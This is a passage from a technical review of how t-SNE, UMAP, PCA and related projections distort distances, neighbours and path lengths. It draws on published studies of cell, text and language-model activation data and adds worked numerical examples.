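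Clear clusters help only to a limited extent. Snoeck and colleagues analysed random graphs in which links are more likely within groups than between them. When every point is linked to every other point in its group, the bound for α up to 1 depends on the number of groups, not the number of points. Above α = 1, where the map must leave a gap between the distances of neighbours and non-neighbours, the bound grows with log n however distinct the groups are. A map can still show the clusters correctly, because the definition concerns individual neighbours.

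These theorems apply to every projection, including UMAP, when the graph is one of the hard ones. They don't show what fraction of neighbours a two-dimensional map has to lose, because a single misplaced pair violates the definition. Snoeck and colleagues leave that question open, along with the case of data that lie on a smooth surface.

### The same map from different data

Earlier proofs showed that t-SNE separates clusters on the map if they are round and far enough apart in the original space. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) considered the converse, whether separate clusters on the map imply well-separated clusters in the data.

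For each point i, t-SNE turns the distance d to another point j into a weight:

weight from i to j = exp(−d² / 2σ_i²) / (sum of the same expression over all other points)

Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−C / 2σ_i²), so the factor cancels. Multiplying all the distances by a constant has no effect either, because t-SNE adjusts σ_i to compensate. A dataset can therefore have an "impostor" with very different distances and exactly the same t-SNE maps.

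Bergam and colleagues measure cluster strength with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no separation. They prove that for any clustered dataset and any fraction, however small, there is an impostor dataset with that fraction of the original's score and the same possible final t-SNE maps. Even a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

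A version of their construction works for activations of length 1. It shrinks each activation, then restores its length to 1 by adding a component in a new direction, a separate one for each activation, perpendicular to everything else in the data. If the added component accounts for 90% of the squared length, the cosine between any two activations falls to a tenth of its original value.

| | Original | Impostor |
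|---|---|---|
| Cosine within a cluster | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Cosine between clusters | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Angle within a cluster | 37° | 85° |
| Angle between clusters | 78° | 89° |
| Silhouette score | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Both datasets have the same order of distances and the same t-SNE maps, so a reader can't tell from the gap between the clusters on the map whether the angles in the original space differ by 41 degrees or by less than 4.

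The proof covers only t-SNE. Bergam and colleagues also tested UMAP on 2,638 blood cells and found that its maps of the original data and of an impostor looked much alike, although the clusters changed places. The match should be closer with UMAP's cosine setting. In the example above, each cosine distance D becomes 0.1D + 0.9, which doesn't change UMAP's neighbours or weights. Under the published formulas and with the usual starting layout, UMAP therefore processes both datasets identically, except that random sampling makes individual runs differ.

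This property also has the benefit of leaving t-SNE largely unaffected by independent noise in many dimensions, which adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. When Bergam and colleagues sampled two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the dimension rose. The t-SNE maps still correctly showed two clusters, but they didn't show how small the difference in distance had become.

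The same mechanism makes maps of nearly equidistant data unstable. Bergam and colleagues prove that any two possible t-SNE maps can come from two datasets whose squared distances agree as closely as one likes. They took 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by at most about 1%, and obtained very different maps. UMAP was also highly unstable on these datasets. Bergam and colleagues chose the changes to produce particular pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how much random noise of the same size would alter a map.

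### One added point, and points far from the rest

Adding a single point can also change a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. When they added one point at the average of the data, the clusters disappeared from the map.

In high dimensions, the average of a set of points is closer to almost every point than the points are to each other. For a large set of equidistant points, the squared distance to the average is about half the squared distance between two points. If the average is added to the data, it becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every point, and t-SNE pulls the other points towards it. The same effect can occur with cosine distance. If every pair of activations has a cosine of 0.25, the average direction has a cosine of about 0.5 with each of them.

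Bergam and colleagues prove a result for the extreme case in which t-SNE uses only each point's nearest neighbour. In that case, adding one point gives exactly the same possible maps for a dataset with no clusters and for one with a silhouette score of 0.42. The evidence for ordinary settings is experimental. A single added point affected UMAP less, probably because it takes up only one of each activation's links, but adding several changed the shapes of UMAP's clusters considerably.

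Remote points have the opposite problem. In a large dataset, the gap between one point and the rest in a final t-SNE map can't exceed about 3.27 times the width of the rest (or 3.27 map units, if the rest occupy less than one unit), however far away the point is in the original space. In experiments, t-SNE tended to put such outliers at the edges of clusters, while UMAP often put them inside. There is no matching theorem for UMAP, but the experimental result is consistent with its weights, which make a remote activation's links as strong as those in a tight neighbourhood. An activation far from all the others could therefore appear in the middle of a cluster.

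Bergam and colleagues tested both effects on 2,225 BBC news articles covering five topics, which the language model RoBERTa had converted into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 points placed between clusters halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE map, whereas adding 1,100 distant outliers left the clusters intact.

### Data that vary in only a few ways

The worst cases may not apply to activations. Data in a 2,560-dimensional space can vary in only a few ways, and their intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the data. If 10,000 activations lie on a flat sheet, PCA can reproduce every straight-line distance between them exactly. The packing bound doesn't prevent this, because that many points on a flat sheet can't all be equidistant.

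But a low intrinsic dimension isn't enough, partly because cosine distance violates the triangle inequality, which distances on a map always satisfy. So no map in any number of dimensions can reproduce all the cosine distances along a steadily turning trajectory. At best, distances on the map can be proportional to angles or straight-line distances, which the reader must then convert to cosine distances.

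Curvature also limits how well a flat map can preserve distances. Activations of length 1 lie on a sphere, and even the two-dimensional surface of an ordinary globe can't be flattened without distortion. A flat map that preserves the angular distance from the pole to every point on the equator has to stretch the equator by 57%. For a circle 20 degrees from the pole, the stretch is 2%. A set of activations that spans a narrow range of angles may therefore fit well in two dimensions where a wider set would not.

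A two-dimensional map can fail to preserve angular or cosine distances on a closed loop, even though the loop's intrinsic dimension is one. Suppose four activations A, B, C and D lie at equal intervals around a circle centred on the origin, so that neighbours are 90 degrees apart and opposite points are 180 degrees apart. To keep these angular distances, a map must put B halfway between A and C, because 90 + 90 = 180. It must put D at the same point for the same reason, but B and D should be 180 apart. Cosine distances, which are 1 between neighbours and 2 between opposite points, lead to the same contradiction. A map can preserve the straight-line distances, because the circle already lies in a plane.

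The packing bound can still apply to a long trajectory. Suppose a trajectory runs in straight segments through a 2,560-dimensional space, with one corner on each axis and every corner the same distance from the origin. Its intrinsic dimension is one, because a single number locates any point along it. Yet the 2,560 corners are equidistant from each other, so on any plane map the greatest distance between them is at least 24.8 times the smallest. A map could show the distance travelled along this trajectory by drawing it as a straight line, but the direct distances between its points would then be wrong.

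That trajectory has a high doubling dimension because many equidistant points fit into one ball, so a low doubling dimension is a stricter condition. Even that condition doesn't guarantee low distortion. Snoeck and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Gupta, Krauthgamer and Lee that some sets of distances with a fixed doubling dimension don't fit into Euclidean space of any dimension without distortion that grows with n.

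An estimate of intrinsic dimension, such as those made for activations in arithmetic tasks, therefore can't show on its own that a faithful two-dimensional map exists. The data must also be nearly flat, and their direct distances must fit in a plane. Even then, UMAP may not find the map, as Damrich and Hamprecht showed with a flat ring.

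## Measured distortion on real data

The most relevant measurements of distortion in UMAP projections come from single-cell biology, where each point is a cell and its coordinates are the activity levels of its genes. Most compare the projection with Euclidean rather than cosine distances in the original space.

UMAP processes cells and activations in the same way, and a plane can't preserve all the distances in either kind of data, so projections of activations should contain the same kinds of error. The size of the errors may differ because it depends on how the data are arranged. The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance matters less for activations scaled to length 1, since both then rank pairs in the same order. Log-normalised gene counts don't have equal lengths, so the two distances can rank pairs differently. Gene counts also contain measurement noise, whereas a language model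 computes essentially the same activation each time it processes the same text. The argument in the biological debate that the original distances are mostly noise is therefore weaker for activations.

### Neighbours, rankings and distances among cells

Chari and Pachter tested maps of mouse neurons, mouse embryos and cultured stem cells. As is standard, they first used PCA to reduce the gene data, typically to 50 dimensions, and then used UMAP or t-SNE to reduce it to two.

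The study compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original space with its 30 nearest on the map, using Jaccard distance. This is one minus the number of cells on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so it is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two lists share about 14 cells, so the maps typically lost more than half of each cell's neighbours. The loss generally grew with dataset size.

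Some of this loss came from PCA, since many neighbours had already been lost when the data was reduced to 50 dimensions. But skipping PCA didn't help and often made the result worse. When Chari and Pachter compared the UMAP and t-SNE maps only with the PCA data they were made from, the average Jaccard distance was above 0.8, which corresponds to fewer than about 10 shared neighbours out of 30.

They also tested whether the maps preserved the order of distances between groups. For each cell type, they ranked the other types by average distance, once in the original space and once on the map. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.4 or less, at least 33% lower than for the higher-dimensional PCA data, and some rankings were reversed. A reader who concludes from such a map that type A resembles type B more than it resembles type C could easily be wrong.

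To test distances, Chari and Pachter found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight embryo cells in which all the members were about equally far apart. That distance was small in "near" groups and large in "far" groups. UMAP scattered both kinds of group in the same way, so a reader of the map couldn't tell them apart. UMAP's local rescaling, which gives tight and loose neighbourhoods the same weights, would produce this effect.

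Within groups of equidistant cells, and within groups of nearest neighbours, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance was 4 to 200 times as high on the two-dimensional map as in the original space. The higher-dimensional PCA data largely kept the original ratio, so most of this distortion came from the reduction to two dimensions. Groups this small can be drawn in two dimensions with less distortion. For example, seven equidistant points can be drawn as a hexagon with a point in the middle, which gives a ratio of only 2. But UMAP and t-SNE have to place every group at once, among thousands of other cells.

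Maps also misrepresented how much two conditions overlapped, which matters when comparing activations from two models or two kinds of prompt. Chari and Pachter combined data from embryos grown inside and outside the uterus and counted how many of each cell's neighbours came from the same condition. With one way of preparing the data, the conditions were well mixed in the original space but less so on the map. When the data were prepared another way, some populations were completely unmixed in the original space, but the conditions looked well mixed on the map. In a separate test, two methods of merging pancreas datasets produced similar mixing in the original space, but UMAP showed one result as mixed and the other as separate.

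Biologists sometimes draw arrows on a map to show how cells develop, computing them from neighbours on that map. When Chari and Pachter changed UMAP's n_neighbors setting from 17 to 50, the inferred paths changed. Across their tests, some paths pointed in the wrong direction, some lost their continuity, and some new ones appeared. They also fitted UMAP to a cell dataset and used it to place evenly distributed random points, which took on a structure like that of the cells. A researcher who fits UMAP to one set of activations and later adds a new conversation could see a similar false structure.

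Most of the main results were similar with Manhattan distance, which sums the absolute differences between coordinates, so the problems are not specific to Euclidean distance. However, Chari and Pachter didn't test cosine distance.

### The elephant-shaped map

In their best-known experiment, Chari and Pachter used Picasso, a neural network that forces data into any chosen outline while trying to preserve the distances between cells. They mapped three datasets into the shape of an elephant, then measured how well the distances between cell types and the spread within each type correlated with those in the original space. The elephant scored about as well as UMAP, t-SNE and densMAP, and better than UMAP and t-SNE on spread. They concluded that the shapes on ordinary maps are arbitrary too.

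Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but rejected the conclusion. They argue that both scores measure distances, whereas biologists mostly use maps to find groups. A two-dimensional PCA map scored best on both, even though its cell types overlapped heavily. They therefore added four measures of neighbours and groups.

| Measure | UMAP and t-SNE | PCA map and elephant |
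|---|---|---|
| How often a cell's 10 nearest neighbours on the map are of its own type | Above 90% | Below 62% |
| Share of the 10 original nearest neighbours kept on the map | 15% to 40% | Below 5% |
| Silhouette score (how compact and separate the types are) | More than 0.3 higher | |
| Agreement between clusters found on the map and the cell types | More than 0.25 higher | |

A map can lose most of the original neighbours and still score above 90% on type. Lause and colleagues explain that the replacements tend to be close by in the original space and of the same type. The type labels came from clustering, which could bias the comparison, so they repeated the analysis on simulated cells with known types. PCA again preserved distances best, and only UMAP and t-SNE separated the types.

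The neighbour scores from the two papers are compatible. Keeping 15% to 40% of the neighbours corresponds to a Jaccard distance of about 0.92 to 0.75, in line with the averages above 0.7 that Chari and Pachter found with longer neighbour lists. The papers differ more on how well the maps predict cell types. Chari and Pachter used 50 neighbours and found that two-dimensional maps did consistently worse than higher-dimensional data. Lause and colleagues used 10 neighbours and mostly different datasets, and found that UMAP and t-SNE did as well as the original space or better.

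Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores on the maps than in the original space. They suggest that high-dimensional distances are a poor guide to cell types and that preserving them may be undesirable. That view is reasonable for finding cell types, but for measuring how far apart two sets of activations are, the higher scores are an error because the map shows more separation than the data contain.

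Both sides agree that two-dimensional maps distort distances, and both advise against using them for further quantitative analysis. They disagree on three points:

- **Exploration.** Chari and Pachter call the maps "counter-productive" for exploring data. Lause and colleagues recommend them for forming hypotheses about clusters and outliers, which researchers should then check in the original data.
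- **Arbitrariness.** Chari and Pachter consider the elephant about as faithful to the data as a UMAP map. This is true of their distance scores but not of the neighbour and cell-type scores in the reply.
- **The value of the original distances.** Chari and Pachter treat their loss as a defect, while Lause and colleagues think it may help to reveal groups.

The reply addresses only the elephant argument, not the ranking results or the inflated distance ratios. It takes a more favourable view of UMAP, but both sides advise against using the maps quantitatively, which would include calculating path lengths from map coordinates.

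### Maps of text

Text collections are closer to a language model's data. Atzberger, Cech and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions*, made 38,941 maps of newsgroup posts, song lyrics and documents on seven school subjects. They represented each document in six ways:

- as plain word counts
- with one of three topic models (LSI, NMF and LDA), which describe a document by groups of words that tend to occur together
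- with Doc2Vec, a small neural network
- with BERT, an early transformer language model.

They then applied MDS, t-SNE, UMAP and self-organising maps, which assign points to places on a grid. For UMAP, they varied n_neighbors from 2 to 200 and min_dist from 0 to 0.99. For t-SNE, they varied the number of steps, the step size and perplexity. Perplexity, the counterpart of n_neighbors, ranged from 5 to 55.

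Most of the analysis compared maps with each other to see how much a map changed when the researchers altered the random seed or one setting. A local score measured whether documents kept their seven nearest neighbours and whether those neighbours belonged to the same categories. A global score measured how well the distances between documents, and between the centres of categories, correlated across the two maps.

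When only the seed changed, t-SNE kept neighbours most consistently by a wide margin, while UMAP had the most consistent overall layout. Changing a UMAP setting by one step altered neighbours considerably but the overall layout much less. Changing t-SNE's settings had less effect on both. UMAP's local detail, which it is designed to preserve, was therefore the less stable part of its maps. Their consistent overall layout may simply reflect UMAP's usual starting layout.

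In one test that also involved the original data, Atzberger and colleagues added random noise to the word counts and checked whether the maps changed about as much as the relationships between documents did. t-SNE reflected local changes best, and in most cases t-SNE and UMAP reflected global changes best. But a map can change by the right amount overall even when the wrong distances change.

Topic models gave more stable neighbours than Doc2Vec or BERT when the settings changed. Atzberger and colleagues suspect this is because Doc2Vec and BERT produced vectors with more dimensions (50 and 768), which projections may distort more. If so, projections could distort activations with thousands of dimensions even more, although the representations also differ in other ways.

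The group's earlier study, *Large-Scale Evaluation of Topic Models and Dimensionality Reduction Methods* (Atzberger, Cech and colleagues, 2023), scored the accuracy of more than 45,000 maps of five text collections by how well they preserved the local and global structure of the original documents, and recommended t-SNE. Atzberger and colleagues report that BERT vectors did poorly in that evaluation.

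### Activations and word vectors

Few studies have directly measured distortion in projections of language-model activations, and none appears to have published a comparison of the original cosine distances with distances on a two-dimensional UMAP map.

Specht and colleagues came close to measuring how well UMAP preserves cosine distances. They scaled activations to length 1, so the Euclidean distance between two activations determines their cosine distance. At each layer, they used UMAP with 30 neighbours to reduce the activations of 100,000 tokens, then compared the distances between 20,000 pairs before and after the reduction. The normalised error was 10 to 12 in early layers and 3 to 4 in later ones.

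These numbers are weak evidence about two-dimensional maps, partly because Specht and colleagues reduced the activations to 50 dimensions, where distances are much easier to preserve than in two. They also reported the raw error without first matching the scale of the UMAP output to that of the activations. Vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, whereas UMAP's output can have almost any scale. If every distance came out ten times as large as the original, all the ratios would be correct, but the error would be nine times the original distances. The fall in error in later layers could therefore mean that UMAP did better there or that the activations were farther apart. Clusters did not become clearer as the error fell, since the share of tokens that belonged to a cluster dropped from about 0.65 to 0.4.

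*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how Gemma, Mistral and Llama models represent emotion by applying UMAP to tables of distances from each model. For each layer, it tried 3 to 12 neighbours and kept the setting with the highest trustworthiness, a score that penalises false neighbours on the map. Positive, neutral and negative items formed fairly coherent groups, as they did with classical MDS. Agreement between two such different methods supports a claim about the groups, but trustworthiness doesn't test whether the distances between the groups are right.

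Evidence on text vectors is similar. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) used simulated documents with three topics, whose vectors form a roughly triangular shape. It reports that UMAP can curve or warp this shape but generally keeps the clusters. This judgement is based on the pictures rather than a distance score.

In *Do not get lost in projection*, Blanco-Mallo, Bolón-Canedo and Remeseiro tested UMAP's cosine setting on Word2Vec vectors, which represent words by the contexts they occur in. They mapped the ten words most similar to each of "dream", "paris", "car" and "computer". Cosine distance gave tight, well-separated groups but could hide finer differences within them, while Euclidean distance gave looser groups. The researchers judged these maps by eye, so the tighter groups don't show that the cosine setting preserved cosine distances better.

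On simple two-dimensional shapes, the cosine setting often merged classes or distorted their structure. One dataset was two concentric circles. If the circles are centred on the origin, points that lie in the same direction on each have a cosine distance of 0, so the distance gives UMAP no basis for separating them. Merging them isn't a defect if only direction matters.

### Multidimensional scaling and the crowding problem

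MDS tries to preserve distances directly, but it can't always reproduce cosine distances because they can violate the triangle inequality. For three activations that point at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, the cosine distance is 0.134 between neighbours and 0.5 between the first and last. A version of MDS that minimises the squared errors in these distances puts the points on a straight line, 0.211 apart. This makes the distance between neighbours 58% too long and the distance from first to last 15% too short.

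A researcher can avoid this by converting each cosine distance D to √(2D), the straight-line distance between activations scaled to length 1. In the example, the distances become 0.52, 0.52 and 1.00, which fit exactly on a plane. Classical MDS on the converted distances gives the same result as PCA on the scaled activations.

This removes only the problem with the triangle inequality. Many datasets still need more than two dimensions, and methods that try to preserve all their distances tend to make clusters overlap. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) illustrates this crowding problem with 5,000 points in ten clusters whose centres are equally far apart in ten dimensions. The clusters overlapped heavily on a PCA map.

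Coda and colleagues' method maps each cluster separately, then arranges the pieces to match the original distances. The ten pieces formed a ring of radius 4.40, but each piece was about 7.32 across, so only about four could fit without overlap. Doubling the target distances between clusters removed nearly all the overlap. The clearer picture contains a deliberate error, but the size of that error is known and is the same for every pair of clusters. UMAP and t-SNE also add space between clusters, but the reader doesn't know how much.

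### What PCA does to angles and distances

PCA's first step, subtracting the average activation, leaves straight-line distances unchanged but can greatly change cosine distances.

Suppose every activation has length 1 and is the sum of a shared part and an individual part perpendicular to it, and the individual parts average to zero. If the shared part makes up 80% of the squared length, two activations with perpendicular individual parts have a cosine of 0.8 and a cosine distance of 0.2. Centring the activations (subtracting their average) removes the shared part, so the cosine falls to 0 and the distance rises to 1. In this case, centring multiplies every cosine distance by five, which preserves their ratios.

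Centring can nearly erase differences in cosine distance when the size of the part that all activations share varies. Suppose this common part makes up 80% of the squared length in half of the activations and 95% in the other half, and the remaining individual parts are all perpendicular to each other. Pairs within the first half have a cosine distance of 0.2, and pairs within the second half have a distance of 0.05. After centring, both distances are close to 1, so the fourfold difference almost disappears before PCA drops any dimensions. A cosine calculated from PCA coordinates therefore describes angles around the average activation, not around the origin.

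Straight-line distances on a PCA map are easier to interpret. Dropping dimensions can shorten a distance but never lengthen it, as long as the researcher doesn't rescale the axes. For activations scaled to length 1 before PCA, half the squared distance on the map is therefore a lower limit on the original cosine distance. For example, two points 0.6 apart on the map must have a cosine distance of at least 0.18. Distances on a UMAP map don't guarantee a lower limit on the original cosine distance.

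There is no matching upper limit, so two points that coincide on a PCA map may still be far apart in the original space. On average, the map keeps the same share of squared distance as it does of variance. If the first two components hold 30% of the variance, the average squared distance on the map is 30% of the original average. Individual pairs can differ widely from that, and Chari and Pachter note that equidistant points can appear to have structure or outliers on a PCA map.

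### Preserving angles between points

*Sailing in high-dimensional spaces* (Fischer and Ma, 2024) introduces MERCAT, a projection designed around angles rather than distances. For any three data points i, j and k, MERCAT tries to preserve the angle at i between the directions to j and k. Cosine distance uses the angle between two activations as seen from the origin, which is not normally a data point, so MERCAT does not preserve that angle.

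MERCAT places the points on a sphere. It starts from a PCA layout wrapped around part of the sphere and moves the points to reduce the average squared error in the angles. To save time, each step calculates the angles at a given point using 64 randomly chosen points instead of all of them. MERCAT can't match every angle exactly, because the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180 degrees on a sphere but to exactly 180 in the original space. The excess grows with the share of the sphere that the triangle covers.

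Fischer and Ma compared MERCAT with UMAP on four biological datasets and the even digits from MNIST. They scored distances by rank correlation, where 1 means the map keeps the order of all distances and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. They scored angles by ordinary correlation and neighbours by the share of cells common to two lists of 50, which is one minus the Jaccard distance.

| Dataset | Distances: UMAP | Distances: MERCAT | Angles: UMAP | Angles: MERCAT | Neighbours: UMAP | Neighbours: MERCAT |
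|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human blood | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Mouse pancreas | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Mouse bone marrow | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Cells at different stages of division | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Even MNIST digits | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

UMAP's distance correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.75 across datasets, so the result for one is a poor guide to another. Changing the settings didn't reliably help. On the bone marrow data, the correlation stayed between 0.73 and 0.74 when n_neighbors was raised from 15 to 500. densMAP's correlation was no higher than UMAP's on two datasets and at most 0.07 higher on the other three.

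UMAP did poorly even on some data that was already two-dimensional, as it did on Damrich and Hamprecht's flat ring. On points arranged as a smiling face, it preserved neighbours well, scoring 0.79, but its distance correlation was only 0.11. MERCAT scored 1.0 for distances on the same data.

Fischer and Ma designed MERCAT to preserve angles, so its advantage there is unsurprising, but it also preserved distances better than UMAP in all five real datasets. t-SNE kept more neighbours than either, with scores of 0.20 to 0.35. Fischer and Ma argue that the usual trade-off between local and global accuracy comes from the choice of algorithm rather than from a theoretical limit. Their results support this for some datasets, but on the MNIST digits MERCAT improved distances and kept fewer neighbours.

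The MERCAT evaluation did not include language-model activations or a comparison against cosine distance. MERCAT maps data onto a sphere, and distances were measured along its surface, so a flat printed version adds further distortion. The reported results make MERCAT a promising alternative for showing the order of distances, but a rank correlation doesn't measure the ratios needed to compare path lengths.

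## Path lengths and decay rates: worked cases and simulations

A map that keeps every distance in the right order has a rank correlation of 1, but the decay rate it gives can still be wrong by a factor of two.

### Decay on a map with the right order

Suppose the cosine distance between a model's activations and a reference activation starts at 0.8 and has a half-life of 10 steps, meaning that it halves every 10 steps:

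D = 0.8 × 2^(−t/10)

If distance on the map is proportional to the square root of D, it decays as 2^(−t/20), halving every 20 steps.

| Step | Cosine distance | Map distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

Both distances fall from each row to the next, so their rank correlation is 1. Their ordinary correlation across these five rows is 0.985, so neither score reveals the error.

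The square root is a realistic choice. A PCA map that preserved every straight-line distance between activations of length 1 would give exactly these map distances, because straight-line distance is √(2D). A reader who knew this could square the map distances and recover the correct half-life. No single formula works for UMAP, because the relation between cosine distance and map distance varies across the map.

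More generally, if map distance is proportional to D^p, the map multiplies the decay rate by p. A comparison of two trajectories' decay rates still holds on the map if p is the same for both. If p differs, the trajectory that decays faster in the original space can appear to decay more slowly on the map.

### Shrinking steps at even spacing

UMAP's local rescaling could hide a decay altogether. This is an inference from the published formulas, not a measured result.

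In this example, activations turn within a plane towards a final direction. The remaining angle starts at 60 degrees and halves every 10 steps. The first step covers 4 degrees and the 51st covers about 0.13 degrees, 1/32 as much.

Every activation away from the ends of the trajectory has the same pattern of neighbours, apart from scale. The angle to the next activation is always 6.7% of the remaining angle, the angle to the previous one is 7.2%, and the angle to the next but one is 12.9%. Ten steps later, all these angles are half as large, and the cosine distances are about a quarter as large. Multiplying all the distances around a point by a constant doesn't change UMAP's weights, so each of these activations gets the same pattern of links and weights. An evenly spaced chain would produce the same kind of graph, and nothing in the graph would make UMAP draw the later steps shorter.

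On an evenly spaced map of 100 steps, the distance to the final point falls linearly, halving after 50 steps, then after another 25, then after another 12.5. In the original space, only 1.9 of the 60 degrees remain at step 50, but on the map the trajectory appears to be halfway to the final point and has not slowed down.

Real maps would probably be less regular. A PCA starting layout contains some of the shrinkage, and UMAP's later adjustments may not remove all of it. Activations also vary for reasons unrelated to the decay. Once the steps are smaller than this variation, the late activations become neighbours in no particular order, and UMAP would draw them as a cluster. Because UMAP expands dense regions, the cluster's size would depend more on how many activations it contains than on how much they differ.

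### Steps between activations that are not neighbours

Adding up step lengths makes sense only if a given length means the same thing everywhere on the map. UMAP treats all unlinked pairs alike, so the length of a step between two unlinked activations is not calibrated.

In a large collection, most steps may run between activations that UMAP doesn't link. Suppose a researcher maps 1,000 ten-turn conversations, with one activation per turn, and that activations with the same turn number are more alike than activations from the same conversation. Each activation's 15 nearest neighbours would probably all come from the 999 others with its turn number, so UMAP would probably not link successive activations in a conversation. None of the conversation's nine steps would then have a calibrated length on the map.

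Adding other data can also change a path. Ten activations spaced 10 degrees apart along an arc span 90 degrees. With three neighbours each (not counting the activation itself), they form one connected chain.

Now suppose we add five activations within 2 degrees of the fifth and five more within 2 degrees of the sixth. Activations in the same group are at most 4 degrees apart, while those in different groups are at least 6 degrees apart. Each activation's three nearest neighbours are therefore in its own group, and no link joins the fifth activation to the sixth. The graph splits in two and contains no information about how wide the gap should be. In the original space, the path through the ten activations is still 90 degrees long, because the angle between two activations doesn't depend on the rest of the dataset.

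Path lengths from separately fitted maps are not comparable. Fitting all the trajectories together puts them on the same map, but each path then depends on which other trajectories the researcher included.

### Adding up cosine distances

Calculating path length in the original space avoids these errors, but cosine distances are still unsuitable for adding up, because their sum shrinks as the steps get smaller. If an arc of angle Θ (in radians) has n equal steps, the sum is

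n × (1 − cos(Θ/n)) ≈ Θ² / (2n)

For an arc of 90 degrees:

| Steps | Sum of cosine distances | Sum of straight-line distances | Sum of angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.414 | 90° |
| 10 | 0.123 | 1.569 | 90° |
| 90 | 0.014 | 1.571 | 90° |

The straight-line distances are for activations of length 1. Their sum settles at 1.571, the true length of the arc.

This can reverse a comparison. A trajectory that turns 45 degrees in a single step has a sum of 0.293, more than twice the sum for one that turns 90 degrees in ten steps. If each token is a step, a long response that turns through the same angle as a short one gets a lower score just because it has more tokens.

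A researcher can avoid the problem by converting each cosine distance D to an angle, arccos(1 − D), before adding. Angles obey the triangle inequality. *Spectral Principal Paths* (Tian, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses this inequality to bound how far a concept's direction can turn between the first and last layers of a language model.

### Variation and sampling rate

Summed angles are independent of the number of steps only when the trajectory is smooth. Activations also change from token to token with the particular words, and this variation adds to the angle at every step.

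Suppose each activation on the 90-degree arc has a smooth part of length 1 and an independent part of length 0.1, perpendicular to everything else. The independent part makes up only 1% of the squared length, but it puts two otherwise identical activations 8 degrees apart. The summed angles are then 121 degrees for ten steps and 732 degrees for 90 steps, although the two ends are still 90 degrees apart. The sum of cosine distances falls from 1 for a single step to 0.22 for ten, then rises to 0.90 for 90.

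With frequent sampling, path length therefore mostly measures the variation. Averaging reduces this effect. If each point in the ten-step version is the average of nine such readings, the path length falls from 121 to 94 degrees. Two path lengths are comparable only if they use the same number of steps and the same amount of averaging.

In an example from Tian and colleagues, a concept's direction turns by about 5.7 degrees at each of 32 layers. If the turns are all the same way, the net turn is about 182 degrees. If each turn is in an independent direction, the expected net turn is √32 × 5.7, or about 32 degrees. The path length is about 182 degrees in both cases, so it can't by itself distinguish steady turning from jitter.

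The 5.7 degrees is illustrative, and Tian and colleagues' measurements suggest larger turns. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between the concept directions of adjacent layers averaged about 0.85, or roughly 32 degrees per layer. Independent turns of that size would leave the last direction almost perpendicular to the first, because the expected cosine after 31 turns is 0.85^31, or less than 0.01. Tian and colleagues computed these directions from differences between 80 pairs of prompts, so single activations may behave differently.

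Variation also affects decay rates, because it keeps the distance to the reference above a floor greater than zero. In the half-life example, suppose the reference and every later activation have an independent part of length 0.3. The measured cosine distance then starts at 0.82 and falls to 0.13 at step 40, when the true value is 0.05. The half-life calculated from these two readings is 15 steps instead of 10, even though no projection is involved. To get the correct rate, the researcher has to estimate the floor and fit the decay above it.

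### Random walks that look like smooth arcs

PCA can make random movement look directed. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, with each step in a new random direction. Its PCA maps were smooth Lissajous curves, the figures traced by a point that follows one cosine wave horizontally and another vertically.

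In high dimensions, random steps are almost perpendicular to each other. If each step has length 1, the squared distance between the positions at steps s and t is close to |t − s|. A PCA map depends only on the distances between the points, apart from rotation and reflection. Since these distances are nearly the same for every walk, the PCA maps are nearly the same too.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derive that picture for long walks with many more dimensions than steps. The kth principal component accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, and the position along it at step t of n is proportional to

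cos(πkt/n)

The first component accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%. Because cos 2x = 2 cos² x − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola with no visible randomness.

The same formulas also give the path length. In the original space, the 1,000 steps have a total length of 1,000 and the two ends are about √1,000, or 32, apart, so directness (displacement divided by path length) is 0.03. On the PCA map, the arc is only about 42 long and its ends are about 28 apart, so directness is 0.68. The map keeps 90% of the displacement but only 4% of the path length. So a smooth arc on a PCA map is not evidence of directed movement.

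A path's resemblance to a random walk on a PCA map is not evidence against directed movement. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also tracked the roughly 25 million parameters of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier, during training. In the middle of training, the parameters' path on PCA maps strongly resembled a random walk, although the model was learning to classify images. The main difference was that the first component had a larger share of the variance, as it would if the random walk had a steady drift.

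That study concerns parameters during training, but activations across layers may behave similarly. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the trajectory is a sum of a few dozen steps in thousands of dimensions. If the outputs were nearly perpendicular and similar in size, the PCA projection would be an arc whatever the layers computed. The theory applies less clearly to trajectories across tokens, because the activation at one token isn't generally the previous activation plus a small independent step.

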